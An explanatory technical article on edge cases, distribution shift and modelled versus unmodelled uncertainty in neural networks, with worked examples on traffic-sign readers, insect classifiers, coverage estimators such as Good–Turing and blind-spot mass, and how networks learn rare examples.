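# Edge cases in training data, and how neural networks respond to modelled and unmodelled uncertainty

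## What edge cases, modelled uncertainty and unmodelled uncertainty are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers set by fitting the function to examples. Those examples cover particular conditions, such as certain roads, cameras and months of the year. An edge case is a valid input that is rare or extreme under the conditions in which people use the system, such as a stop sign half covered in snow. Training sets usually contain few edge cases and sometimes none, and how a network responds to one depends a good deal on whether anything in its training represented it. Modelled uncertainty is variation that training represented through examples, simulated disturbances, or an explicit range or probability, and unmodelled uncertainty is variation that training did not represent. Specialists in statistics, computer vision, control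 engineering and vehicle safety use different terms for these ideas, with confusingly overlapping meanings.

### How a network is fitted, and what a test score leaves out

Take a road-sign reader, a network that receives a camera image and names the sign in it. Its developers collect photographs and label each one, which gives pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N) of image and right answer. They choose a loss function L, a formula for how bad an answer is when the truth is y. A training procedure then adjusts the weights of the network h to make the total loss small:

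minimise L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(x_N), y_N)

The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label, so the loss is much larger when the network is confidently wrong than when it is wrong with low confidence. A network with enough weights can memorise its training photographs without learning anything that applies to new ones. Developers therefore add a penalty on complexity, known as regularisation, and hold back some labelled photographs for testing.

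Every photograph contributes one term to that sum, so if speed-limit signs make up half the photographs, they make up half the terms. If snow-covered stop signs appear in three photographs out of a million, they contribute only three terms, and getting them wrong adds little to the total.

The held-back photographs do not fix this, because they come from the same collection as the training photographs. Suppose one sign in 10,000 is half covered by snow and the test set has 10,000 images. On average, the test set will contain one such sign, and there is a 37% chance that it will contain none. A reader that fails only on these signs will score about 99.99%, and one that never fails will score 100%. This difference is too small to choose between them, even though a car relying on the first would drive through snow-covered stop signs.

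So far we have assumed that nothing about the world changes between training and use, but often something does. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples were, in effect, drawn. Distribution shift is a difference between it and the distribution the system encounters in use. For example, a sign reader trained on Californian summers and sold in Norway will encounter snow-covered signs far more often than one time in 10,000, though a stop sign still means stop. Sometimes the right answers change too, such as when a country gives an old sign a new meaning. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2017) states in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* that learning theory gives guarantees only when the training and test distributions are the same.

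### Rare signs, unfamiliar signs and tampered signs

The snow-covered stop sign is rare but valid. It has a right answer, which a human driver would find and which the developers want the sign reader to find. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, describes edge cases as "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". "Unexpected" is stricter than necessary, because developers expect snow but may still have hardly any photographs of it.

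Now suppose that a city puts up a new kind of sign, for a scooter zone, which is missing from both the reader's photographs and its list of labels. This is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that the training distribution makes very improbable or excludes. Because the definition depends on the training data, the scooter sign remains out of distribution until someone retrains the reader, even if it stands on every corner of the city. If the developers took all their photographs in summer, the snow-covered stop sign is both an edge case and out of distribution.

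A third kind of problem is caused deliberately by an attacker. For example, someone might study how sign-reading models fail, then print a patterned sticker and put it on a stop sign. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term "evasion attack" for altering an input so that a deployed model gives the output the attacker wants, and "adversarial example" for the altered input, which may look unchanged to a human. Attackers choose inputs because the model fails on them, so how often such an input appears in ordinary traffic doesn't indicate the risk.

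Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks that hide signs from recognition systems. They used stop signs and 25 mph signs on four car models from best-selling US brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, car and the stand-in network used to design the sticker. The original laboratory studies had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. Where an attack did work on a car, it could work every time. Wang and colleagues suspect that much of the difference between the laboratory and the cars comes from outside the network. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach.

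Vehicle engineers also define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. The standard definition, from the engineering association SAE International (2021), covers restrictions on weather, place and time of day, as well as features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The training data does not have to match the domain. For example, a maker can include snow in the domain but have very few photographs of it in the training data.

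Edge cases also occur well inside the domain. SAE International describes a vehicle that stops for an object too large to drive over, until a remote helper looks through the cameras and sees that it is an empty bag. Regulators still rely on the concept of a domain. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley, the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain in detail, including road types, lighting, weather and other road users.

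### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Dietterich's 2017 article, the printed form of his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are the uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly because it has a model of them. Unknown unknowns are the aspects that its model leaves out. For example, if developers give a sign-reading system a model of how dirty signs tend to get, then dirt is a known unknown. The system cannot predict exactly how dirty the next sign will be, but it can reason about how dirty it is likely to be.

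Dietterich gave two reasons why nobody can build a complete model. One is that the list of things to include never ends, and AI researchers have long had names for two forms of this problem. The qualification problem is that no one can write down all the preconditions of an action. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but there must also be no potato in the tail pipe. The ramification problem is that no one can write down all the consequences of an action.

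His other reason is that a complete model would be a bad thing to have. He summarised the theory of machine learning in a rough proportion:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

By this rule, a model ten times as complex needs ten times the data to keep the same error rate. A model of everything would need more data than anyone could collect. He concluded that every AI system will have to act on a model that is incomplete and partly wrong.

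That was before foundation models, the very large networks that developers train on nearly all the text and images they can gather. Dietterich returned to the subject in *AI in Open Worlds* (2024), where he drew nested regions: what is possible, what the designer knows about, and what the system can represent. In older, narrow systems, the region the system could represent covered little more than the task. With foundation models, in his account, it nearly fills the region of what people know, although the learned knowledge may be unreliable. Data on that scale weakens the argument from the proportion but not the argument from the potato. Dietterich's example of something that would still be new to the system was the Onewheel, a self-balancing board with a single wheel that an automated car might meet on the road.

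### The insect classifier

Dietterich had encountered the problem in his own work. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the insects of freshwater streams every year, and the mix of species in a stream gives evidence of what has polluted it. Field workers collect specimens with a kicknet, and experts in a laboratory then identify each insect at least to genus, which is slow and tedious. His group at Oregon State University set out to automate the identification. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxonomic groups, covering most of the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies of the Pacific Northwest. The researchers trained a vision system on photographs of these specimens, and it reached about 90% accuracy.

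The group then considered real kicknet samples, which contain leaves, twigs, worms and insects from outside the 54 categories. About 1,200 species of freshwater insect live in the United States and about 76,000 worldwide. The group had used discriminative training, the standard choice because it gives the highest accuracy. This method learns only the boundaries between known categories, which divide the entire space of possible images into 54 regions. The system therefore reports a photograph of a leaf as one of the 54 kinds of insect.

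The group tried rejecting objects when the classifier's confidence was low, which would work if leaves landed near the boundaries. A stricter confidence threshold rejects more leaves but also discards more good specimens. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally frequent, was more than 20%. In an imaginary sample of 800 insects from the 54 groups and 200 other objects, a rule with an error rate of 20% would discard 160 of the insects and count 40 of the other objects as insects from the list. Dietterich judged the rate unacceptably high, and in his later talk he called the classifier unusable unless someone solved the problem of new categories.

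The 20% figure dates from 2011, and anomaly detectors, which score how much an input differs from the training data, have since improved on simple rejection rules. But an ordinary neural classifier still has to choose from its list of labels. It divides a total probability of one among them, even when the input is a leaf and none of the labels fits.

The example also shows that "unknown unknown" is an unlucky phrase. Everybody at Oregon State knew that nets pick up leaves. The leaves were missing from the model, which is a different matter, and "unmodelled" describes it better. Control engineers had reached the same usage decades earlier. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace a field that began in the 1950s with autopilots that adjust themselves in flight. Its designers usually assumed that they knew the form of the equations governing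 the aircraft and lacked only some of the numbers. In simplified notation, the response y to a control input u is

y = [W(θ) + Δ] u

Here W is the known form and θ is the unknown numbers, which the controller estimates as it runs. Δ is the unmodelled dynamics, meaning behaviour that is "not known, poorly known, or even deliberately ignored" to keep the computation simple. By the early 1980s engineers had methods proven stable for any constant θ, but the proofs covered only the model, which left out some of the aircraft's behaviour. Work by Rohrs and others in 1982 showed that these methods did not ensure robustness when Δ or outside disturbances were present.

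### Where developers can model uncertainty

Developers of a neural network can represent variation in three places, most directly in the training examples. They can photograph snow-covered signs or digitally add snow to existing photographs. Adding altered copies of training examples so that the network learns to ignore the alteration is called augmentation. Common alterations include rotation, rain and pixel noise.

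They can also write the variation into the training objective, the sum that training minimises. In robust optimisation, they aim for a low loss on each photograph under the worst change within a stated limit, such as any change in brightness of up to 20%, instead of a low loss on the unchanged photograph. The limit is an explicit record of what they modelled.

The remaining place is the output. A network that gives a probability for each label can express doubt between "stop" and "give way", and one that estimates the distance to the sign can give a variance along with its estimate. A classifier typically computes a score ℓ for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

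p(label k) = exp(ℓ_k) / [exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K)]

The K probabilities always add up to one. The network can spread them across several labels to represent uncertainty among those labels, but none of them stands for "something else" unless the developers add such a label and find examples for it.

Improvements in one of these areas may not carry over to another. A sign-reading network may have been trained on many images of snow, have a guaranteed tolerance for changes in brightness and give reliable probabilities on ordinary signs, yet have had no training example that resembles a sign bent double by a lorry. It may still read the bent sign correctly, but its training gives no particular reason to expect that.

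### Why this is not the aleatoric–epistemic distinction

Machine learning has another, better-known division of uncertainty, for which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, wrote a standard introduction. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data anyone collects, because the outcome itself varies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. It is tempting to match aleatoric with modelled and epistemic with unmodelled. But the first division concerns where the uncertainty comes from, and the second concerns whether anything in the training represents it. All four combinations occur, as a network that reads signs and estimates their distance can illustrate:

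| | Modelled | Unmodelled |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Distance readings scatter in fog, and the network outputs a variance that grows with the fog. | The readings scatter just as much, but the network outputs a single number with no variance. |
| Epistemic | Developers train ten copies of the network, and the copies disagree where photographs were few. | A scooter-zone sign is missing from the labels and the photographs, and all ten copies may agree on the same wrong answer. |

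Published sources disagree on what "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" mean. *Safe AI* (2022) equates aleatoric uncertainty with the "known unknown" and epistemic uncertainty with the "unknown unknown". *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) uses "known unknown" for epistemic uncertainty and keeps "unknown unknown" for a further category, ontological uncertainty.

Their example is a universe with two planets. An astronomer who records only how often each planet appears in each patch of sky has a probabilistic model, and the uncertainty about a planet's position at a given moment is aleatoric. If the planets are lumpy but the model treats them as points, the resulting error is epistemic, and better measurements would reduce it. If an unknown third planet alters the orbits, measuring the first two more precisely would not correct the predictions, because the model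 has no term for another body.

This ontological category comes closest to unmodelled uncertainty, but it is narrower because it covers only what the modeller is unaware of. It would exclude the leaves in the Oregon State work, since the group knew about them. Gansch and Adee keep the category separate because, they argue, components that report their own epistemic uncertainty can hardly cope with a third planet, and watching the system in use is a better way to find one.

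A network's estimates of its uncertainty can mislead even without a third planet. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, studied methods that estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. One of these is the deep ensemble, which trains several networks and measures epistemic uncertainty by how much they disagree. They built an artificial problem with a known answer. On the left of the input range, the data had almost no noise but followed a curve that wiggled too fast to learn easily. On the right, the curve was simple and the noise was large. A sound method should give high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

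On the left the ensemble did the reverse. Regularisation had smoothed away the wiggles, so the networks missed the true curve, and they missed it in the same way. Because they agreed, the epistemic estimate stayed low. The error went into the noise estimate instead, and simple algebra shows why. If the true curve is f, the network's curve is g and the true noise variance is σ², the variance that best fits the data is

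σ² + (f − g)²

In this problem, the true variance at the input 0.1 is 0.0001. If the network's curve is off by 0.5 there, the best-fitting variance is about 0.25, which is about 2,500 times too large. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot measure epistemic uncertainty completely because they have no access to the true curve. The researchers list distribution shift as a further source of this uncertainty. A developer who trusted the ensemble's output would decide that more data could not help on the left of the range, when the networks needed more data there.

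## Measuring how much of the world a training set covers

A network's uncertainty estimate can stay low in places where it needed more data, so researchers have also looked for ways to measure coverage from the data itself. Coverage is the degree to which the training data represents the situations a system will meet. Nobody can count the situations missing from the data, but statistics offers a partial workaround that uses the situations that appear only once.

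### Estimating the chance of something new

McAllester and Schapire trace Good–Turing estimation to wartime codebreaking in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. The German navy's Enigma cipher machine used a three-letter sequence as part of its key, and operators picked the sequence from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. Books tend to fall open at creased pages, so operators often repeated earlier choices. Alan Turing wanted to estimate the probability that the next sequence would be one they had already used. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

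Suppose the developers of a sign reader record 1,000 scenes on the roads where people will use it and sort them into kinds, such as "stop sign, snow, dusk". Let n be the number of scenes, f₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once, f₂ the number that appear exactly twice, and so on. The estimated probability that the next scene will be of an unseen kind is

f₁ / n

This works because a scene removed at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the other 999 only if that kind appeared exactly once in the full sample, and the chance of picking such a scene is f₁/n. More generally, a kind with probability p is absent from n independent scenes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected total probability of unseen kinds and p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected value of f₁/n. These amounts are nearly equal for a rare kind, because 1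 − p is close to one. McAllester and Schapire prove that on average the estimate is off by at most 1/n.

The same reasoning works for kinds with little support. If the scene taken out belongs to a kind that appeared three times, the remaining scenes contain two examples of it. The total probability of kinds seen exactly r times is therefore about (r + 1)·f₍ᵣ₊₁₎/n, which is the general form that Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, give. Adding up the terms from r = 0 to r = t − 1 gives the probability that the next scene is of a kind seen fewer than t times:

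(f₁ + 2·f₂ + … + t·f_t) / n

Here is an example with 1,000 scenes. Kinds that appeared more than five times make up the rest of the sample.

| Times a kind appeared | Number of such kinds | Scenes they account for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 |

The estimated probability of an unseen kind is 60/1,000, or 6%, and that of a kind seen fewer than five times is 235/1,000, or 23.5%. A simpler method, plug-in estimation, treats each kind's share of the sample as its probability. It gives 19.5% for kinds seen fewer than five times, because it adds up only the first four rows and assigns no probability to kinds missing from the sample.

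How far to trust the 6% depends on what the developers are willing to assume. A standard approximation that Chang and colleagues tested in simulations gives a 95% confidence interval of

f₁/n ± 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2·f₂) / n

which here is 6% plus or minus about two percentage points. McAllester and Schapire proved an upper limit that holds for any distribution and any sample size, but it is much looser. For these 1,000 scenes it guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that unseen kinds have a total probability below about 35%. Small probabilities are harder still. Favaro and Naulet (2023), in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, proved that no estimator can keep the relative error small for every distribution. A developer may learn that unseen kinds are uncommon without being able to tell whether they make up one scene in 10,000 or one in a million.

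All of this requires independent scenes, and video frames are far from independent. If the camera saves every scene as two nearly identical frames, n doubles to 2,000 and every kind in the set appears at least twice. The estimated probability of an unseen kind then drops from 6% to zero, even though the roads have not changed.

### Blind-spot mass

Suppose the sign reader is right 99% of the time on kinds with at least five examples and 80% of the time on the others. Its overall accuracy is

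0.765 × 99% + 0.235 × 80% = 94.5%

This looks respectable, but about 86% of the errors come from less than a quarter of the scenes. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, built a measure for deployed systems on this kind of calculation. They call each distinguishable situation a state x. P(x) is its probability in use and N(x) is its number of examples in the sample. Blind-spot mass at a threshold τ is the total probability of the states with too few examples:

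B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with N(x) < τ

In the road example, 23.5% is an estimate of B(5). The general version of the accuracy calculation is

accuracy = [1 − B(τ)] × accuracy on supported states + B(τ) × accuracy on blind states

Pal and colleagues applied the measure to wearable motion sensors, which use a small model to recognise what the wearer is doing. They took two people's recordings from the public PAMAP2 dataset and cut them into 1,533 five-second windows. When each state was an activity, such as walking, there were 14 states, averaging about 110 windows each. They then divided each activity into six bands by the tilt of the chest sensor and found 44 states in the data. Dividing again into three bands by how vigorous the movement was gave 78 states, averaging about 20 windows each. Blind-spot mass rose with each division, even though the recordings stayed the same.

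Their most striking result is that states with fewer than five examples held 94.9% of the probability in datasets from two unrelated domains. One was their own wearable dataset, which they divided more finely than PAMAP2. The other was 275 hospital admissions from the public MIMIC-IV demonstration database, where a state was the first four digits of the patient's main diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence that such poor coverage is a general property of deployed systems.

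The match is weak evidence because the result depends on how narrowly the researchers defined the states. Blind-spot mass would be zero with a single state, and 100% if the states were so narrow that no two windows shared one. In the hospital data, 94.9% is 261 of the 275 admissions. That leaves 14, so at most two diagnosis codes can have occurred five or more times. With so few patients spread over many possible diagnoses, a figure near 95% is unsurprising, and it would fall as more patients arrived.

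Pal and colleagues present blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method, but they calculated their results with plug-in probabilities, which give unseen states no weight. At a threshold of one, the plug-in method always gives zero, whereas Good–Turing estimation gives f₁/n. The PAMAP2 windows start every 2.5 seconds, so each shares half its readings with the next, a mild form of the duplicated-frame problem.

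Their illustrative calculation has a more serious problem. They weight each state by how much an error would matter and set the threshold at 150 windows. Walking has 307 windows, which is above the threshold, so it adds nothing to the total. Forward falls have 122 of the 1,674 windows and the full weight, so they add 0.073, and backward falls add the same. If these were probabilities in use, the wearer would spend nearly 15% of the time falling. It is sensible to include extra recordings of falls in a training set, but then how often a state appears in the data no longer reflects how often it happens. To estimate P(x), developers need a separate sample from the conditions of use, with no enrichment or balancing. They can then count the training examples for each state in that sample.

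The accuracy equation holds for any division of inputs into two groups. Pal and colleagues also say that coverage sets an upper limit on accuracy, but that follows only if accuracy in the blind states is low, and they did not report accuracy for those states. A network that has learned to recognise walking at five tilt angles may also recognise it well at a sixth.

### Counting combinations of factors

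Combinatorial coverage does without probabilities. Developers list the factors that might matter, such as weather, lighting and type of sign, and the values that each can take. They then count how many combinations of values appear in the data. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft paper from NIST, explain why software testers usually look at small combinations. Most software failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. With k factors of v values each, the number of possible combinations of t values is

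C(k, t) × vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. Ten factors with five values each give nearly ten million complete descriptions of a scene but only 1,125 pairs of values, and a single photograph covers 45 of those pairs.

Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate the calculation with four animals:

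| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

Three factors with two values each have 12 possible pairs of values. The table contains ten of them, so its two-way coverage is 83%. The two missing pairs are hair without live birth, as in a platypus, and ocean habitat without live birth, as in a penguin. Three-way coverage is only 50%, because the table contains four of the eight possible triples.

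Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a version of the measure that counts the combinations present in one dataset but absent from another, so developers can compare their training data with data from a new place. Lanus and Freeman describe a test on aerial images of aircraft in which a model trained on Southern California lost accuracy in Northern California, while a model trained on Northern California lost none in the south. The northern images covered 10% more of the pairs found in the south than the southern images covered of the pairs found in the north. In a related experiment, researchers added a few images from the new location to the training set. Accuracy improved more when they chose images containing missing combinations than when they chose the same number at random.

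The evidence is mixed on whether missing combinations predict individual errors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) used a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy was higher on test digits whose combinations had all appeared in training than on the others. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) used SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. How often the parts of a command appeared in training, separately or together, was only weakly related to whether the network translated it correctly. A score based on how the network represented those parts internally was a better predictor. According to the study, these representations depend on the training procedure and the random starting weights as well as on the data. Counts of the data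 alone may therefore miss part of what makes a combination difficult.

Developers must also choose the factors, and a poor choice can make the coverage figure misleading. Lanus and Freeman describe a way to check the choice by leaving one combination out of the training set, training a new model, and comparing its accuracy on test images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, the hour of day and the type of landscape affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were right. The season affected only how many it found. The maximum angle of the camera away from vertical affected neither, so there would be little point in collecting more images to cover it.

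*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) points out that factors with a continuous range, such as temperature, have to be divided into bands. As with blind-spot mass, someone has to choose how fine the divisions should be. Someone must also decide which combinations are possible. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) measured how well training data covered pairs of a class and a visual attribute in several image collections. In CUB, a collection of bird photographs, 53.9% of the pairs had no coverage. Some of those pairs must be impossible, such as a species in a colour it never has. The study still found that lower coverage went with weaker internal representations, and most of this pattern remained after balancing the number of images per class.

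The basic measure counts a combination as covered even if it appears in only one photograph out of a million. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge this limitation and describe early work on measures that account for frequency.

### Distance in a learned feature space

Both approaches so far need someone to divide the world into kinds or factors. An alternative is to use the features a network has learned. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers that serves as its position in a high-dimensional space. Images the network treats as similar tend to lie close together. Developers can store the positions of all training images and measure how far a new image lies from them.

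Suppose a two-dimensional space contains five training images, at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (6, 6), and two new images, at (2, 3) and (6, 5). Each new image is exactly 1 away from its nearest training image, so they are equally well covered by that measure, even though the second has only one training image nearby. The distance to the second-nearest training image distinguishes them, at about 1.4 for the first and 5 for the second. Using the distance to a still further neighbour requires more training images nearby for a new image to count as well covered.

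Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, used the 50th-nearest neighbour. They wanted a definition of a corner case, the car industry's usual term for a rare and difficult situation, that did not depend on people listing examples. One earlier list had included traffic jams, although some cars on sale drive themselves only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an input x with a right answer y for which

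P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

where P_D is the distribution of the training data. They separate semantic cases, where an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise ordinary scene, from covariate cases, where something such as fog changes the whole image. Because this definition depends only on the training data, it picks out out-of-distribution inputs rather than edge cases.

Researchers trained a network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather, and tested whether an image's distance from the training data could separate those scenes from others. Their main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image lies further from the training data than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Distance scored about 99% or more on Indian streets, on another driving dataset, and on scenes with rain, snow or darkness. Some of these collections also came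 from other places and cameras, which may have made them easier to tell apart from Cityscapes. On Cityscapes scenes with added fog, the score was 85%.

The fog result is less worrying than it looks, because the light fog that was hard to detect also did less harm. Schmidt and colleagues varied the thickness of the fog and scored it with a closely related method that estimates density directly. The score was 68% for the lightest fog and 98.5% for the thickest. One network's accuracy at outlining objects, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 75.8 in the lightest fog to 68.5 in the thickest.

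If the features stay fixed, adding training examples can shorten the distance from a given case to the nearest training example but cannot lengthen it. *AmbiModBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how cells respond when researchers alter a gene, uses this distance to measure coverage. With 10% of the training set, a simple regression model did no better than predicting the average response. Its advantage over that baseline became detectable somewhere between 10% and 25% and kept growing with more data. The amount of data and the distance changed together, so the experiment does not show which produced the improvement.

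### A coverage check for a nuclear reactor

Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023), in *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, judged coverage by the network's uncertainty instead of by distance. A digital twin is a computer model that tracks the state of a physical system from its measurements. Theirs was a neural network that used pump speeds, flow rates and other readings to estimate the peak temperature at the centre of a reactor's fuel, which operators cannot observe directly. They trained it on simulated accidents in which one of the reactor's two main coolant pumps slows down. They decided against checking whether each reading was within its training range, because physical laws connect the readings, and a set of readings can be physically impossible even when each one is within range.

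They produced many versions of the network and used the spread of the versions' predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty. If the spread at some moment in a simulated accident was larger than for 99% of the training data, they classified that moment as uncovered. To test this rule, they defined the truly uncovered moments as those where the network's error was large. For a simple network, all four of their measures of correct classification were at least 0.95 across three sets of test accidents combined.

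It did worse when they moved to a recurrent network, which is designed for sequences, and to more complicated accidents. An ensemble of ten such networks gave the best results, but at first the rule classified 978 of 11,578 moments as covered although the error was large. That number fell to three after they adjusted the thresholds for uncertainty and for what counted as a large error. They chose the new thresholds on the same 14 accidents they used to report the result, so the number would probably be higher on new accidents.

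The test also counts an input far from the training data as covered if the network gets it right by luck. Wang, Dinh and Lin noticed this in accidents where the second pump did not speed up to compensate. Some predictions matched the true temperature even though the predicted trend was wrong. An ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer, as in the artificial problem that Jiménez and colleagues built, and this error matters more for safety.

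The approach also doesn't transfer automatically to images. Schmidt and colleagues averaged a network's uncertainty over all the pixels of each street scene. For one network, the AUROC on Indian streets was 9.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network was usually more uncertain about the familiar streets. Wang, Dinh and Lin left distance and density methods for future work.

### Factors that nobody named

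Learned features remove the need for a list of factors, but they miss things too. A network keeps the features that helped with its training task, so two situations that differ in other ways may have the same features. Schmidt and colleagues also averaged the features over the whole image before measuring distance, which dilutes anything small. When they added a block of white pixels to imitate a camera fault, their density method did not reliably detect blocks that covered less than about 0.7% of the image. A dangerous object far down the road can be smaller than that. They use a separate pixel-by-pixel method to look for unfamiliar objects.

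The failures of lists of factors are easier to see. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), a study of data for testing automated vehicles, distinguishes coverage from completeness and warns that a database can score highly on coverage while its scenarios leave out relevant aspects of the recorded traffic. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) similarly criticizes methods that describe scenarios with tags, because they rely heavily on expert knowledge and cannot detect an unknown scenario that the tags do not describe.

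In one method it reviews, developers try to account for unknown scenarios by assuming an extra category with a chosen probability. They can then calculate how many scenarios they must record to have a good chance of including one from that category. If the probability is one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent scenarios for a 95% chance of recording at least one. But they also have to recognise it. Suppose the next scene added to the sample of 1,000 road scenes contains a scooter-zone sign, and the annotators, who have no label for it, file it under "no entry", which already has many scenes. The number of kinds seen once stays at 60 while n rises to 1,001, so the estimated chance of meeting something new falls slightly.

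## How networks learn from rare examples

Suppose 1,000 of the sign reader's million training photographs, or 0.1%, show snow-covered stop signs. The developers can't predict from this number alone how well the network will read such signs, because that also depends on the other 999,000 photographs, the size of the network and the training method.

### Why average loss neglects rare kinds

If each kind of photograph g makes up a share p_g of the training set, and the network's average loss on that kind is L_g, the average loss over the whole set is

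p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K

At the start of training, the network performs about equally badly on all the signs, so the snow-covered ones contribute about 0.1% of the loss and have a similarly small effect on the weights. The network uses most of those weights for every kind of sign, since its early layers detect edges and colours in all the photographs. The common signs therefore largely determine which features the network learns.

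Rare examples can account for a larger share of the loss later in training. Suppose snow-covered signs make up 0.1% of the examples. If the loss falls to 0.01 on the common signs and stays at 2 on the snow-covered ones, the snow-covered signs contribute 0.002 of a total average loss of about 0.012, or 17%. Whether the network then learns them depends on whether it has the capacity to represent more features.

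Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked this out for a simplified network that can hold N features and has to learn several tasks. If task k makes up a share π_k of the data, and its j-th feature accounts for an amount λ_kj of what there is to learn about the task, the feature's utility is

u_kj = π_k × λ_kj

A network with room for N features reaches the lowest average loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 99.9% of the training data and has four features worth 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0005, while a rare task makes up the other 0.1% and has one feature worth 1. The rare feature's utility is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which ranks fourth. A network with room for three features uses all three for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. In the experiments, training for up to ten times longer did not lower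 the loss further.

Small networks also forget rare tasks between examples. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then presented its examples in one large batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and forgot it before the next one, while wide networks retained enough to build on. The team then inserted invented tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks.

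A developer who watches only the average loss can miss differences in how well models learn rare facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small language models on invented biographies in which each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. They compared standard 16-bit arithmetic with a 4-bit format that needs fewer computing resources. The final loss differed by only 0.5%, but the 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to recall the same proportion of facts. The people who appeared 256 times accounted for half of all the facts in the training text, so the average mostly reflected facts that both models could already recall.

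### Why it can pay to memorise a single example

Regularisation discourages memorisation, but Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that the best achievable accuracy may require it. He defined how far a training procedure memorises the example (xᵢ, yᵢ) as

P(right on xᵢ, trained with it) − P(right on xᵢ, trained without it)

The value is high when the network gets the example right only because that example was in the training set.

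His argument concerns kinds that appear exactly once among n training examples. Some have a true frequency of around 1/n and will probably turn up again, so memorising the label improves accuracy by about 1/n. Others are so rare that memorising them brings almost no benefit. A learner can't tell the two apart from a single example, so to memorise the useful ones it has to memorise the useless ones too, including some with wrong labels. In a long-tailed distribution, kinds with frequencies around 1/n make up enough of the total for memorising them to matter.

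Feldman gave a numerical case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and failing to fit one costs about 0.47/n in accuracy. With ten equally common labels, a guess is still right a tenth of the time, so a learner that fits none of these examples loses about

0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 7 percentage points

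Even the best learner has an error rate of about 15% here. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 17% of future cases will be of unseen kinds, and nine in ten guesses on those will be wrong, which also gives an error rate of about 15%.

The calculation assumes that a learner cannot predict the label for a kind of example before seeing one. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes later proofs that reach similar conclusions, but says it is unclear how far they apply to more typical datasets.

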